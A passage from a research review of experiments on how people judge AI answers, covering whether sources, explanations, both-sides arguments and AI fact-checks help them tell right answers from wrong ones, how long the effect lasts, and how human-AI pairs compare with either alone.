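Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Readers of AI answers seldom get such feedback, so the shift may be smaller in ordinary use. Stakes can also counteract it. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately. However, *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses the possibility that people put in less effort as the AI improves. If they do, their sensitivity could fall as well.

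To check whether people need stronger evidence to flag an error when errors are rare, a builder can run the main test with many known errors and a second, smaller one at the tool's real error rate. If people's threshold for flagging an error is higher in the second test, adding known errors to their ordinary work may help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried this on a platform where people label images of blood cells, 20% of them cancerous. People received feedback on some of the images, for which the answers were known. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest.

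## What experiments show about judgement

Several experiments on judgement report results separately for right and wrong answers, so readers can see whether a tool helped people tell the two apart or only made them accept more answers.

### Adding sources to an answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sources most directly, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. For each one, they saw an answer from an invented AI called Theta, without being told that it was wrong half the time. The answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

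| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Adding explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Adding sources without explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points and raised acceptance of right ones by six. The six-point rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was statistically significant.

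People clicked a source for 22% to 28% of the answers that had sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and 20% for those who had no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have done better partly because they were more careful. The four-point gap between having unopened links and having no links could be due to chance.

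People accepted 63% of the wrong answers even after opening a source. This is disappointing because Kim and colleagues had checked the sources and found them all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, while a tool's links are often worse. The wrong answers were also unusually easy to expose, since an AI had been asked to argue for each one and the attached pages tended to give the correct fact. When a real tool is wrong because it repeated a bad source, the linked page will contain the same mistake.

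The click rate can be higher. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people talked through similar tasks on a video call and, when sources were available, checked them 64% of the time. An observer and an hour-long session presumably made them more thorough.

People could have spotted some errors without clicking anything. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

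Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the tool is wrong. When people saw sources alone, they accepted wrong answers about 9 percentage points less often than when they also saw an explanation, but they accepted right answers about 6.5 points less often too. Sources alone therefore give higher average accuracy only if more than about 43% of the tool's answers are wrong. If the tool is fairly accurate, leaving out the explanation makes sense only if the builder cares much more about users accepting wrong answers than about them rejecting right ones.

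These results are compatible with the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, in which citations raised trust even when some of them were bad. Here too, when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Yet people accepted fewer of these wrong answers when links were added, probably because the links led to accurate pages that contradicted the answers. People can't use an irrelevant or broken link to correct an error. Participants in the trust experiments also rated answers rather than deciding between two of them, so those experiments couldn't have detected an improvement in decisions.

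### Explanations and arguments for both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that compared AI explanations with the evidence itself. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation it had written from those passages. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and a fifth saw both the passages and the explanation.

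ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong, including people in the groups that never saw it.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
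| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were almost equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and with the passages (73%), and the explanation let them judge each claim in 1.0 minute instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen no evidence. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly improve accuracy, and people took as long as they did with the passages alone.

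Showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but they lost much of the benefit of correct explanations and did no better than with the passages. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim but third when arguing for it, and some readers believed the false ranking. People mostly judged claims by which argument sounded stronger, which is a weak test when a model can invent facts for either side.

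According to the figures in the table, arguing both sides gives higher average accuracy than a single explanation only when more than 40% of the explanations are wrong. This is close to the threshold of about 30% estimated earlier for debates. Both thresholds are rough, because each group had only 16 people and each person judged about four claims on which ChatGPT was wrong.

This experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Current models would make fewer errors on these claims, but people may still respond to the remaining errors in the same way. *To Believe or Not To Believe* describes a CSIRO experiment in which people given one-sided AI explanations accepted about 60% of wrong answers, compared with 65% in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

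The quality of the explanations also depended on retrieval. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80% of the time when the ten passages contained all the evidence needed, and 68% when they didn't. Readers can't tell from an explanation whether evidence was missing, unless the tool reports what it failed to find.

### AI fact-checks of headlines

Some tools give a verdict on a claim the reader has seen elsewhere. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw checks written by people, some saw checks written by ChatGPT, and some could choose whether to open ChatGPT's checks. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

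The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks made no clear difference, although they correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines.

ChatGPT's poor record on true headlines helps explain this. It confirmed only three of the 20, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. The human checks helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. The experiment therefore compared informative human checks with mostly uninformative AI ones, and can't show how people would respond to an AI as accurate as the human fact-checkers.

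It does show how a bad verdict can do harm. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 13 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because people took the lack of a "false" label as a sign that the headline was true. That result comes from just two headlines. Still, a tool that labels most false claims should make clear that "unsure" does not mean "probably true".

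### What remains after ten days

Accurate verdicts help people while they are using the tool. People may also judge better afterwards, either because they remember the correction or because they have learned how to check. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 961 US adults and a fact-checking chatbot that searches for evidence.

One group used the chatbot to explore the evidence, choosing, for example, to look into a source or see opposing arguments. Another read the chatbot's verdict with its supporting sources. A third checked claims on the web without the chatbot, and a control group read unrelated news. About ten days later, without the chatbot, all groups judged five new claims, and all except the web-search group also judged five claims from the first session again.

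| Group | Accuracy after the session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with the chatbot | 84% | 58% | 59% |
| Read the chatbot's verdict | 84% | 58% | 61% |
| Searched the web themselves | 73% | – | 77% |
| Read unrelated news | 59% | 49% | 61% |

The chatbot groups started about 25 points ahead of the control group. Ten days later, they were eight or nine points ahead on the same claims. On new claims, they had no advantage. People had kept part of the correction but apparently hadn't learned to check claims by themselves, even when the chatbot had led them through the steps.

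The 77% for people who had searched the web is less certain than it looks. The researchers recruited that group later than the others and did not assign people to it at random. Only 46% of it returned for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, and people who are good at checking claims may have been more willing to come back. Churina and colleagues report that the group stayed ahead even under a worst-case adjustment for dropout. But its members had practised without the chatbot and were tested without it, while the chatbot groups had to change methods. Some may also have kept looking claims up, as the researchers had told them to in the first session, and the researchers didn't log their searches.

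The randomised comparison between the chatbot and the unrelated news is much stronger evidence. It shows no lasting gain in skill from one session, though repeated use might have a different effect. The paper is inconsistent about whether the chatbot ever gave a verdict to people who explored the evidence, so it is unclear whether withholding one would help. The averages also combine claims the chatbot got right with claims it got wrong. Professional fact-checkers had already ruled on nearly all the claims, which made it easier for the chatbot to find the right answer.

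Churina and colleagues also cite a month-long study by Rani and colleagues, which 67 people completed. Talking with an AI about news immediately improved people's accuracy, but by the fourth week their accuracy without the AI had fallen, mainly because they missed more fake items.

A smaller experiment seems to point the other way. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI*, had 31 people rate the credibility of climate posts from −5 to +5, first alone, then with AI advice, then alone again on new posts. The average rating fell from −1.2 to −2.3 with advice and was −2.0 afterwards. All nine posts had misleading headlines, so the lower ratings were justified. But without any accurate posts, the experiment can't show whether people had become better at spotting misleading posts or more suspicious of all posts. It also had no control group, and the third test took place in the same session,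 not days later.

### Lawyers and doctors

Controlled trials of professionals using cited AI answers are hard to find, and the most informative one used law students. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and with no AI. Each of the 127 students completed six realistic assignments, two under each condition, with the conditions assigned at random (Law Quadrangle, a University of Michigan magazine, 2025).

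LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved quality on four of the six assignments, by 8% to 15% with Vincent and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. The gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. These results were still better than those of an earlier trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz's *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

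The students' finished work contained 3 hallucinations with Vincent and 11 with o1-preview. An abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* adds that the number with Vincent was about the same as with no AI. With so few cases, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if the tools were equally reliable. The counts also don't show whether Vincent made up less or its sources helped students catch what it made up. A builder would need to know which, because only the second would mean that the students checked better.

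*Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI* (Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a clinical search assistant with practising physicians. It reports more valid answers with the assistant and similar response times, and calls for larger trials. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that physicians rejected the assistant's errors. If the assistant was usually right, physicians who copied it would also have given more valid answers.

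Use of these tools has grown faster than this evidence. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* cites the company's own figure that over 40% of US physicians consult its answers, which include citations, every day. The review describes the studies of the service as heterogeneous.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A person with an AI may do better than the same person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Pooled reviews suggest this is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), so a typical person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard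 deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

This comparison is slightly unfair to the pair. Researchers pick the better partner after seeing the scores, so the one they pick will tend to have been lucky. If the person, the AI and the pair were all equally good and each average came from 50 results, the pair would appear to lose by about 0.08, which is too small to explain the whole gap.

The gap was calculated from only 171 results, because few experiments also test the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the review, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Results varied enormously between experiments, so any particular product could perform very differently from the average.

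The team's earlier review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found a loss of 0.23 with mostly older kinds of AI. Pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that pairs lost on decisions but gained on creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Judging an AI's answer is a decision, and the AI is increasingly the stronger partner, so tools for checking evidence are used under the conditions in which the reviews found losses.

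In the newer review, AI help improved people's scores over working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation. This could happen even if explanations don't improve judgement, because when the AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its answers will raise their scores.

People sometimes accept too little AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and people judging news headlines. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. The advice was usually just a label or a probability, which is easier to ignore than a fluent explanation.

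Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each decide independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they differ. This was more accurate than giving a person the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 points overall. For dermatologists it added 3 points, whereas explaining the AI's advice added nothing. The method requires a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

However, the tiebreaker may add less than this suggests. The AI correctly disagreed with the first person in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%. The tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and rejected its answer 47% of the time when it was wrong, so disagreements were settled correctly in 0.21 × 0.71 + 0.13 × 0.47 = 21% of all cases. Following the AI in every disagreement would also have given the right answer in 21% of all cases. On these rounded averages, the procedure mostly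 prevents people from ignoring good advice and does little to catch bad advice.

Conversation with an AI may help people more than advice from one. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with an AI. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to above what either achieved alone. Llama 3.1 8B added 16 points, though it scored only 39% alone. People improved even on questions the AI had got wrong alone, by about as much as going from 40% to 60% correct.

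By contrast, the same analysis of an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with explanations, found that people with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann attribute the difference to conversation, which is plausible because people can ask for a step again or challenge it. But the two datasets also differ in their tasks and models, and a reader can check a line of algebra without leaving the chat, which is rarely true of a factual claim. When Kim and colleagues had their 16 interviewees repeat factual and mathematical tasks with follow-up prompts, 44 of 47 final answers stayed the same.

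### When tools helped and when they only raised acceptance

The sensitivity and threshold measures introduced earlier can separate these two effects. A higher threshold means more reluctance to reject the AI's answers. The table gives rough values calculated from the published averages.

| Experiment | What people saw | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | −0.33 | 0.61 |
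| | With explanation | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| | With sources | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| | With both | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| | Passages | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| | Explanation | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| | Arguments for both sides | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| | Passages and explanation | 0.95 | 0.65 |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources improved people's sensitivity and hardly changed the threshold. Explanations mainly raised the threshold, with or without sources. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, every aid improved sensitivity, but the groups were too small to show which aid improved it most. The explanation, which included a verdict, raised the threshold much more than the passages did. Arguing both sides brought the threshold back down without making people better at telling true claims from false ones.

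Tools therefore helped most clearly when they gave people accurate evidence that the AI hadn't written and that could contradict its answer. When the added text only argued for the answer, it mainly made people more likely to accept it. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who got a written explanation also read less of the evidence beside it.

Getting people to accept an AI's answers more often can still improve their average accuracy, as it did for Si and colleagues' participants, but it doesn't protect them when the AI is wrong.

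People also have to read the evidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source caught about 17 percentage points more errors than people who had no sources. People who were given sources opened one for a quarter of the wrong answers, so opening sources can account for an overall gain of at most about four points. If they had opened sources about 1% of the time, as people do with Google's AI Overviews, that gain would have been less than 0.2 points.
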